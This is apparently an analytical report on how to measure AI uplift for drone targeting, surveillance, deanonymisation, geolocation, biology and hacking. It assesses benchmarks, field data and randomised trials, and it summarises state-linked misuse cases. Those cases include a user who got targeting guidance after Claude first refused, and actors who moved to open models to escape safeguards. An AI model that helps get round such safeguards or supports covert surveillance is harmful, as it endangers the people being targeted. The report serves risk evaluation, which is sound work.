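Anthropic called the map the missing piece and expected that success on the whole task would suddenly become possible once a model could draw a good one. Later reports suggest it was roughly right. *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass Drone-Bench. World Journal's *危險無人機？*, which is based on reporting by SFGATE, says that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored above 90%, almost as well as code written by people. The two accounts don't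 quite agree, because a model must do at least as well as the team to pass.

The article also describes an Andon Labs video that opens with a request to ChatGPT to find and follow a person, then shows a drone tracking its target from room to room. A newer model has therefore probably overcome the failure that stopped Fable 5, but one video isn't enough to establish how often the software works or whether it would work in another building. Anthropic said that assessing operational capability would require more realistic and varied experiments.

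### Reported hit rates from Ukraine

The similarity between Opus 5's simulated hit rate and the success rate of drones in Ukraine is a coincidence, so it doesn't validate the simulated scores. Opus 5 hit the parked, high-visibility vehicle on 80% of its launches. Drones that steer themselves on the final approach are now common in the war in Ukraine, and CSIS gives a success rate of around 70 to 80% for Ukrainian drones with autonomous navigation, compared with 10 to 20% for drones without it.

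The CSIS figures come from interviews with dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed that the figures were correct. This agreement is some evidence for the figures, but the report gives no count of launches and hits, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting high figures.

CSIS summarises the rise in mission success, from 10–20% to 70–80%, as a three- to fourfold improvement, and Breaking Defense (2025) repeated that summary. These ranges allow an improvement of anywhere from 3.5-fold (20% to 70%) to eightfold (10% to 80%), and their midpoints give a fivefold improvement. CSIS also reports that highly skilled operators typically succeed on 30 to 50% of missions without such guidance. For them the improvement would be roughly twofold, so much of the apparent gain depends on the human pilot's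 skill.

About three months after the CSIS report, Stepanenko (2025) gave a less favourable account in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, written for the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group. She found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said they had trouble homing in on moving targets and that their cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. Stepanenko also describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

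She gives no hit rate, so her account doesn't directly contradict the CSIS figures. Both could be right if the high success rate came from a small number of drones in fairly favourable conditions. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

Her finding about scale is now out of date. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that short-range attack drones began to get AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, followed by longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. United24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets and offering the tech*, from May 2026, also describes drones using machine vision in the last several hundred metres of flight. Wide adoption suggests that the guidance is useful but doesn't establish a hit rate. Modern Ghana's *Ukraine* cites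 a more recent figure, a success rate "above 80%" for the Hornet, one of the AI-assisted drones. The figure comes from a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones. The channel has little reason to exaggerate the drone's success, but its claim is still weak evidence for a precise number.

The two sets of figures measure different things, so better records from the front would not make them comparable. In Anthropic's first task, each flight began in the air, 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle that was already in view. A real mission can fail long before that point if the drone loses its signal or the operator never finds a target. The standard for a hit also differs. One of Kimi K3's simulated flights counted as a failure because it missed the parked car by 1.86 metres. CSIS explains that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact point.

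The AI also does a different job in the two cases. Ukrainian drones carry small vision models, and Breaking Defense reports that developers retrained publicly available models on front-line combat data. Anthropic tested whether a language model could write guidance software from scratch in a dozen attempts, and in the first task it also counted the early drafts. Nobody can tell from the Ukrainian figures how well Opus 5's software would work in flight, or from Opus 5's score how much a language model would have helped Ukraine's engineers.

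### Ranking, trends and prediction

People use simulated scores to rank models, track progress over time and predict what will happen in the field. A simulator can be good enough to rank models but useless for predicting field results.

The simulator can rank models correctly even if its hit rates are wrong. If every model's hit rate halved on real hardware, the order would stay the same. The order could change if some models depended more than others on the simulator's simplifications. Some of Opus 5's lead probably comes from the small simulation it wrote for itself, and the lead might shrink with a real drone, which would be harder to model accurately. On the other hand, simulating first saves launches, which matters more when each failed launch may destroy a drone. Large differences in score will probably remain on real hardware, but small ones are less reliable.

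Tracking a trend also requires a fairly stable relation between simulated and real performance. If simulated hits rise from 20% to 60% while real hits rise from 5% to 15%, the simulator overstates the hit rate but correctly shows that it tripled. If newer models are only better at exploiting the simulator, real performance may not have improved. A simulated test can also hide progress. On Drone-Bench, the map can improve gradually for months while the whole task keeps failing, until the map is just good enough for the drone to get through the door. Drone-Bench is also becoming less able to show further progress because the best models now score close to the team's level or above it.

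Simulated scores can predict field performance only if the numbers themselves are accurate, and checking that requires flying the same programs in the simulator and in the air. With enough pairs of results, one could estimate how many real hits correspond to a given simulated score, and how uncertain that estimate is. Anthropic has published no such pairs for its September tests. The Drone-Bench flight provides one pair for Fable 5, from a slow flight in a single office.

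This kind of conversion would apply only to conditions like those of the test flights. Results from a calm test range wouldn't show how well the software works under jamming, and results from one month of a war might not hold for the next. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their target-recognition software on new operational data because the other side keeps changing its decoys and camouflage.

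## When AI does the work of scarce intelligence analysts

An intelligence analyst usually produces a written judgement about who somebody is, where they are and whether they matter. A language model can write one without any hardware, whereas drone software has to work in the air. The model's test scores can still mislead, because the test files may differ from the records of real people.

### Why analysts' time has been the limit

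Surveillance and military targeting both begin with choosing which people, accounts or sites deserve attention and then locating them. Much of the data already exists. Some is public, some is for sale, and an intelligence service may hold the rest. But most records are irrelevant, so somebody has to read them and notice when two concern the same person. Anthropic argues that the labour this takes protects people more than secrecy does. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about people who post under pseudonyms. A skilled investigator could already identify many of them, but few were worth hours of work.

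AI analysis would give a small group a skill it lacked (enablement), while a state would mostly gain volume (amplification), because it could go through records it already holds but never had the staff to read. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on the same day as the tests, describes an exception. In an operation aligned with the Chinese government, an operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach potential informants in Syria in the local dialect, which gave a state-backed operation a new skill.

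### The account-linking and classification test

Anthropic built 200 tasks around fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. A model wrote the messages and posts of invented people on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. The model under test had to link the accounts that belonged to the same person and sort the people into targets with access to useful information, close associates of targets, and bystanders. Anthropic rated 68 tasks easy, 68 medium and 64 hard, based on factors such as the number of accounts and how much evidence connected them.

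Anthropic scored both jobs by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the model's identifications that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the true cases that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. Models with the same F1 score can produce different numbers of false identifications. A model with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 0.72, as does one with 60% precision and 90% recall, but for every 100 true links, the first would report about 7 false ones and the second would report 60.

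Claude Mythos Preview did best at linking accounts. Kimi K3, the open-weight model, roughly matched the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the evidence was noisier and the invented people were more careful. The scores for sorting people were closer together. Mythos Preview again came first and Sonnet came last, while Kimi K3 was level with Mythos 5 and Opus 5, closer to the leaders than it was on most of the drone tasks. Anthropic reports no score for human analysts, so the results don't show whether any of the models matches a trained person.

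Anthropic also found redundant, artificial phrasing in the text, and treats the scores as suggestive of differences between models, not as a measure of how well they would do in realistic settings. A bigger problem is probably that the software that generated the files also decided which accounts belonged together and supplied the clues, so the clues exist and mostly lead to the right answer. In real records, two cousins may share a phone, people lie about where they live, and a joke about a riot can look like a plan for one.

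Lermen and colleagues tested a related skill on real accounts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to name each person. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and declined to guess in nearly all the other cases. It cost $1 to $4 per profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. Lermen and colleagues warn that these users, who had not hidden their identities, are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users.

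A smaller experiment tested the agent under conditions closer to real anonymity. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists whose partly redacted interviews Anthropic had published. The researchers judged that it named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, though they couldn't fully verify the matches.

Recall also depends heavily on whose accounts are in the test. At 99% precision, an automated method used by Lermen and colleagues linked 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, but only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film communities. A model's score on fictional protesters in two cities could therefore be far from its score on any real population.

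### Locating real photographs and posts

Anthropic's geolocation tests avoid the problem of artificial text by using real photographs and posts. The testers know the locations, but the models aren't given them. The table gives the median error, which is the distance from the true location within which half the guesses fell, and the share of photographs that each model placed within a kilometre.

| Model | Photographs: median error | Photographs: within 1 km | Posts: median error |
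|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |

The photograph test used 6,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, excluding those that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The models had to locate each picture without tools. An error of 37 km may put a photograph in the right metropolitan area but not in the right street. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 came within a kilometre 1.7 times as often, so their ranking depends on whether a user needs to identify the region or the neighbourhood.

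No people tried to locate these photographs, so Anthropic used the results of 458 contests in GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street-level image was taken. The results come from *PIGEON* (2023), a paper by Haas and colleagues about an AI system that plays the game. The median error was 151 km for players in the Champion Division (the top 0.01%), 174 km for the Master Division and 1,714 km for the Gold Division. Mythos Preview's median error is about a quarter of the champions', and Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs.

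The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The players could look around and move within the scene, so they had more information than the models. But they saw ordinary roads, while people who post holiday pictures tend to photograph landmarks, which are probably easier to locate. The players were also competing against an opponent, in rounds that became steadily harder. An analyst would have more time and could consult maps.

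*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested eight volunteers on the same images as the models. The volunteers included the researchers and had little or no GeoGuessr experience. The best model, OpenAI's o1, named the right country for 85% of images and the right city for 14%. Results from eight near-beginners are weak evidence of how professionals would perform, and neither study shows how trained analysts would do on the photographs given to the models.

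For the test with posts, Anthropic used 2010 tweets by people whose locations were on record. The models had to locate the homes of 1,697 people from one week of each person's posts, and could search the web. "Home" means the centre of the area where the person posted most, which for some people may have been an office or a college. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, gives a median error of 727 km. All the models did far better, and their scores were close together. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the core ability is now common, though it suspects its privacy restrictions held the best models back.

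Precise answers were rare. At least one of six models placed 135 people, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Of these, 95 had mentioned an identifiable place and 17 had revealed their location through dialect or local references. Anthropic considers the remaining 23 mostly lucky guesses, which leaves 112 people, or 6.6%. Even that figure combines the results of six models. A real user wouldn't have the correct answers, so they couldn't tell which guesses were precise.

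The models might have remembered the answers from their training, because the tweets have been public since 2010. To check this, Anthropic gave each model the pseudonyms of 185 users without their posts and asked the same question. The median errors were 800 to 2,000 km, no better than always guessing New York City, so the models had not memorised who lived where. But a model might still recognise the words of a post that it had seen alongside the post's coordinates. The check on the photographs is more convincing, because Anthropic repeated that test with pictures taken after the models' training data ended and found a similar distribution of results.

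### How much analyst time a model saves

The median file in the account-linking test contains about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 2.5 hours to read it and much longer to analyse it systematically. On average, Mythos Preview produced a complete assessment in about 11 minutes, almost 14 times as fast as a person would read the file.

This ratio doesn't measure the labour saved. The model's 11 minutes use up none of the analyst's time, and an organisation can run many copies at once. The limit is now the time a person spends checking the result. Suppose that this takes an hour, which is an assumption and not a finding. Analyst time per file then falls from 150 minutes to 60, a 2.5-fold saving. Other assumptions give other savings:

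| Analyst's time per file | Files per 40-hour week | Saving compared with reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours (reads everything) | 16 | none |
| 1 hour | 40 | 2.5-fold |
| 15 minutes | 160 | 10-fold |
| 5 minutes | 480 | 30-fold |

Spending an hour checking a model's analysis may save more time than the table shows, because the 2.5 hours covers only the reading. If a proper analysis takes a person eight hours, an hour of checking cuts that time to an eighth. But an analyst who has to read the whole file before trusting the answer saves no reading time. How much checking a model's work needs depends on how often it is wrong and how easily a person can spot the mistakes. An experiment could measure both by giving analysts the same files with and without a model's assessment.

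### When real targets are rare

A model that does well in a test can still flag mostly bystanders in a real population, because bystanders far outnumber targets. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 people, 20 of them targets, with a model that detects 90% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The model flags 18 of the 20 targets and about 200 of the 9,980 bystanders, so only about 8% of the people it flags are targets.

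In general, if π is the share of true targets, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The same model would score much higher in a test where half the people were targets. With 100 targets and 100 bystanders, it would flag 90 targets and 2 bystanders, for a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.94. Among the 10,000, the same detection and false-alarm rates give an F1 of 0.15. For even half the names on that list to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.18%. A high F1 on Anthropic's fictional files would therefore be weak evidence of precision in a whole city unless the files had a similar share of targets.

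Lermen and colleagues recognise this difficulty. Most of their tests assume that every person they look for has a match among the candidates, which they call a best case. If few people have a match, most of an attacker's guesses are likely to be wrong. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over from their test accounts to ordinary ones, even if recall doesn't. They therefore concentrate on methods with very few false positives.

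Because targets are rare, the agency can also save analyst time by having the model screen the files first. With one median-length file per person, reading all 10,000 files would take one analyst 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. If the model screens everyone and the analyst spends an hour on each of the 218 people it flags, the work takes 218 hours, or less than six weeks. That is about a 115-fold reduction, compared with 2.5-fold if a person checks every file. The reduction is larger because nobody opens the other 9,782 files, including those of the two missed targets. For a state with large archives, this saving is probably the more important gain.

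### Who bears the errors

The agency can skip the analyst's check. If it does, about 200 innocent people may face monitoring, questioning or worse, while the agency loses only the effort it spends on them.

Let B be the user's benefit from acting against a true target, and C the user's own loss from acting against the wrong person. With precision p, acting on the whole list is worthwhile for the user if pB > (1 − p)C. At 8% precision, B has to be more than 11.5 times C. A service that must send trained officers after every name has a high C, so it will want a better list. Someone who only wants to harass people online has a C close to zero, so a list that is 92% wrong may be good enough. A government that wants to frighten a community could even see wrongful arrests as useful.

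This inequality leaves out the harm to the wrongly identified person because a careless user doesn't count it. Laws, courts and public criticism can raise C for some governments, but many people who misuse these models face none of them. A model's unreliability therefore protects people mainly from users who care about being right. A shortage of officers, vehicles or weapons to act on the list may be a stronger restraint.

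Anthropic's misuse report describes a case in which a police academy student used Claude in an operation linked to Chinese police and state security. The student used it to produce guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which can include coercive questioning and close monitoring. Claude had refused an earlier request. Anthropic does not say whether anyone checked the names.

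### What Anthropic observed in real operations

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from a Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious groups. According to the summary of trends in Anthropic's misuse report, the unit once had many teams of analysts but is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. If so, this would be large-scale amplification.

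The detailed case study supports only a weaker claim. It describes what was "likely" a religious-affairs intelligence desk, where one operator ran four streams of work and used Claude to translate, summarise and draft files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist organisations, Taiwanese Presbyterians and Falun Gong followers. Anthropic judges that the desk was aligned with the Chinese government, partly because one user claimed to be an information security officer for the state. But the case study doesn't give the earlier number of staff or the monthly output, so readers can't calculate how much work the model replaced or tell whether AI was the reason the office shrank.

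The claimed volume suggests that the office could do little checking. Even at 2,000 investigations a month, one full-time person would have under five minutes for each, and ten people would have about 48 minutes. If each investigation needed 2.5 hours of reading, the old method would have required more than thirty full-time readers. These figures are only illustrative, because an "investigation" could be a long dossier or a one-page summary.

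Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* repeats the claim about the office and attributes it to Anthropic. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that individual employees or contractors can increasingly automate work that once took teams of analysts. He added that AI mostly makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient, and doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target. His account fits the idea of amplification, but it comes from the same company, so it isn't independent confirmation.

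The second well-known case mostly concerns engineers, though it is often described as if it were about analysts. Anthropic reports that a single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can generate a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Claude replaced software engineers by designing and writing the software, while a language model running on local computers does the analysts' work of writing the dossiers. After Anthropic banned the consultant, he could no longer use Claude to develop the software, but the platform could continue to operate.

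Some of the coverage blurs this distinction. PressAfrik's *Anthropic dénonce l'utilisation de l'IA Claude par les services de renseignement malien* quotes a sentence from Anthropic's report saying that the consultant directed Claude to generate the dossiers, but the report says elsewhere that Claude did not analyse them. PressAfrik adds no evidence of its own about the platform. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists. This is independent evidence of what the likely users of such a platform do, but not of the platform's existence, its reach or Claude's part in it.

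Outside evidence is somewhat better for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. According to Anthropic, which found the project at the pilot stage, somebody working for or on behalf of S2T used Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning, about 25 posts at a time. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product, based on a leaked company brochure. The brochure supports the claim that S2T sold such systems, but it is not evidence of how much Claude improved them.

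Other cases indicate how much work Claude did but not how accurate it was. An Iranian unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets, which produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. At ten seconds per tweet, a person would have needed about 430 hours to read them all. Another actor linked to Iran used Claude to compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces from public information. Anthropic doesn't report whether the 39 accounts were the right ones or whether the handbooks would have helped anyone find a ship. Its targeting tests don't show whether the handbooks would have helped either, because they model searching for people in large cities more closely than tracking a moving target on a battlefield.

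All the surveillance cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the Mythos models that scored highest in the account-linking and photograph tests. State-backed users evidently found the weaker models worth using, which suggests they cared more about processing a lot of material cheaply than about getting the highest accuracy. These users may also be hard to cut off from AI. Klein told Axios that some actors moved to open-source models once Anthropic's safeguards became too inconvenient.

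## Controlled trials that compare people with and without AI

The consultant built the surveillance platform in Mali only once, with Claude, so nobody can say how much Claude added. Researchers avoid this problem by running randomised controlled trials. They randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give everyone the same task and compare the results. No other method comes as close to measuring uplift. The effects measured so far are mostly smaller than the models' own test scores would suggest, but the trials have been small and used models that are now old.

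### What random assignment adds

Every participant has two possible results, Y₁ with AI and Y₀ without it. That person's uplift is Y₁ − Y₀, but researchers can observe only one of the two results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in talent, motivation and anything else that might affect the result, including things nobody measured. The AI group's average result minus the other group's average therefore estimates the average uplift. It doesn't show each person's uplift, so an average of zero could mean that AI changed nothing, or that it helped half the participants and misled the rest.

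Comparisons without random assignment are easier to run but harder to interpret. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a three-day hacking competition with 1,078 teams, of which 120 used AI agents. Elite teams with agents had up to 4.1 times the output of elite teams without them. But the teams apparently chose whether to use agents. Those that set them up were probably keener and better organised to begin with, so part of their advantage may not have come from AI.

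A trial measures the effect of having access to AI, which may differ from the effect of using it well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the main analysis keep all participants in their randomly assigned groups, even if they barely used the AI. Counting only the participants who used the AI heavily would reintroduce self-selection.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

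Much of what a laboratory worker knows is tacit knowledge, or skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. For example, an experienced worker can see that a dish of cells is unhealthy and keeps things sterile out of habit. A model can describe such skills, but the reader still has to acquire them through practice. This is the main reason to expect less uplift in laboratory work than in tasks done on a computer.

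*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 used only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with a list of goals but no instructions. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

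Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* used five tasks to represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial can't reproduce on its own. The researchers chose the main measure in advance, which was success at all three core tasks. The paper also gives the completion rate for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
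|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row represents four people who succeeded with AI and five who succeeded without it. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large loss to a large gain. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have made the AI group's rate higher.

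If success at each core task had been independent of success at the others, about 2.0% of people with AI and 1.2% of people without it would have completed all three, based on the rates in the table. The actual rates were several times higher. This is partly because participants had to succeed with the cells before they could attempt the virus, but probably mainly because a few able people succeeded at several tasks. The result would change if chance put one or two more of these people in one group.

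After the main analysis found few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI raises the chance of success at a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but it does make a very large effect unlikely. Participants with AI also did better on 21 of the 22 steps into which the last four tasks were divided. These steps aren't 22 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four.

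Some of the participants' feedback fits the idea of tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show movements that text can only describe. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The pattern across tasks fits less well. Experts had expected novices to struggle with growing cells because it depends so much on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group succeeded, and AI seemed to help most on this task. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. Their gain in completion rate narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059). It was significant among those who attended nearly every session (80% with AI, 63% without), but that comparison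 leaves out people who dropped out, and AI may have influenced who stayed. In DNA assembly, part of the problem was the models' advice, which often included the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were correct at about the same rate as the others.

### Novices answering questions on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked only on computers. The study was by researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered questions from six tests, alternating between AI and the internet alone from one question to the next. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one longer task each and were randomly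 assigned to work with or without AI. Time limits ran from 1.5 to 13 hours. Only the second part was strictly a randomised trial, because the ten people alternated in a fixed order.

Overall accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and they grow faster than accuracy. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but results that depend so heavily on ten people may not hold for other novices.

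On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts using only the internet scored 22%. In all, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison favours the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question while the experts had 15 to 30.

Participants showed no gain from AI on one long virology task, scoring 53% with it and 58% without it. All of them had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, since it no longer had to find the information. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

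Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, and the novices with AI scored 25%. The novices evidently either failed to get the best answers out of the models or didn't trust them.

### Why the two results differ

Chance probably can't explain the difference between the laboratory and on-screen results, because the upper limit of the laboratory trial's pooled estimate is 2.62, well below the 3.5-fold rise in accuracy on screen.

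Differences between the models can't explain much of it either. Both studies used models from the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and the laboratory group even received GPT-5 in its last weeks. Differences between the participants may explain a little. Some of those in the study by Zhang and colleagues had experience testing models or writing prompts, whereas the laboratory participants had a four-hour introduction to AI.

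The tasks and the scoring probably account for most of the difference. A novice can copy a model's answer into a written test, so the score depends a good deal on the model's own ability, but in a laboratory the novice has to carry out the experiment. A single mistake at the bench can also ruin days of work, while a wrong answer on a written test doesn't affect the next question. The main measure in the laboratory trial required success at three tasks in a row.

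This doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from tacit knowledge. A trial could separate tacit knowledge from information by asking novices to write a plan, scoring it, and then giving half of them a plan that is known to work. If people with the working plan still failed, they would be missing manual skill. If they succeeded, they would have been missing information, which a better model might supply.

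### Trials with ten people or fewer

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier laboratory trial with only ten participants, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with no laboratory experience. Five had access to OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. They attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three people with AI and one without completed it on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. By the strictest measure, a final chemical analysis, three people with AI and two without had made the intended product.

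Even the first-attempt result is weak, because if AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped volunteers who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small to support statistical conclusions, and argue that such studies should focus on describing how people and AI work together.

During preparations for a trial, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see the laboratory through a camera kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A technician would have ignored this, but the novices found it very confusing. Observations like this show how AI can fail in a laboratory, but not how often it fails or whether it helps novices more than it hinders them.

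In Project Fetch, two teams of Anthropic staff, one with Claude and one without, programmed a robot dog. The team with Claude got further, but teammates share ideas and mistakes, so each team counts as one observation, however many people are in it. One good engineer on the team with Claude could also explain the difference.

Small trials can get more information from each person by randomising tasks instead of people. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a study in which five researchers tried to reproduce the computer analyses in 20 scientific papers, sometimes with an AI agent and sometimes without. They worked significantly faster with the agent. However, all five also co-authored the study, so they knew what it was testing and may have unintentionally worked harder in one condition than in the other.

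### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the test of significance is (1.96 for the usual 5% level), and z₂ on the chance of detecting a real effect, known as the power (0.84 for 80%). The first factor is then 2.8², or about 7.85. The variation term is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The trial therefore needs 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

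The table gives other cases, rounded to the nearest ten. The last column uses the stricter 0.5% level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about the effects of AI.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 730 |
| 5% | 20% | 70 | 120 |
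| 12% | 27% | 110 | 180 |
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 70 | 110 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 | 2,650 |

The fourth row shows what the designers of the Active Site trial expected when they planned it, and the third shows what experts and practised forecasters predicted. Only about 6% of participants actually completed the core tasks. With about 76 people per group, the trial could reliably detect a rise from 5% to 20%, but Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore good evidence against an enormous effect but very little evidence against a moderate one.

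The difficulty of the task matters as much as the number of participants. The Los Alamos procedure was easy enough that most volunteers without AI eventually completed it, which left AI little room to help. Active Site's core sequence was so hard that almost everyone failed. That trial's single tasks and intermediate steps were more informative but are further from the outcome that matters.

Most trials have far fewer than 860 participants. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had worked on such studies. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants in total. Three of the studies will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons, so the published results may not be typical.

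Money is an obstacle to larger trials, though perhaps a smaller one than the cost per participant suggests. One of the organisers of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 860 people would cost about $10.7 million, but the organiser says most of the costs are fixed, so the true figure would be lower. Skilled staff were harder to find than money, and the trial took four people more than a year.

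The 0.5% significance level requires even larger trials, and it isn't obviously right for safety research. A strict threshold protects against reporting an effect that doesn't exist, but when the effect is a new danger, missing it may be the worse mistake. Reporting a confidence interval lets readers judge both risks.

### RAND's hacking trial, and the agents that overtook it

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a similar trial with hacking challenges. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants of different skill levels took part, half of them with AI. The challenges formed three series, each representing a complete attack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost nobody completed the two harder series, with or without AI. On the easiest series, the completion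 rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it, and 5 points higher for technical participants with AI than for those without it.

Most of the estimates for completing a series were not statistically significant, because the groups were small. If half the participants were novices, there were about 40 in each group, and a rough calculation shows that the standard error on the 18-point gain could be as large as 11 points. The 95% interval might then run from about −4 to 40. The 13-point difference between the gains of novices and technical participants would be even less certain, with a standard error of up to 16 points. According to the guidelines, testing whether two kinds of people gain differently takes about four times as many participants as testing whether people gain at all. RAND's trial is therefore only weak evidence that novices gain more.

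Among participants who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences weren't statistically significant either. They also leave out everyone who failed, so they no longer compare randomly assigned groups. If AI helps slower participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, the average finisher with AI becomes slower, which hides some of the benefit.

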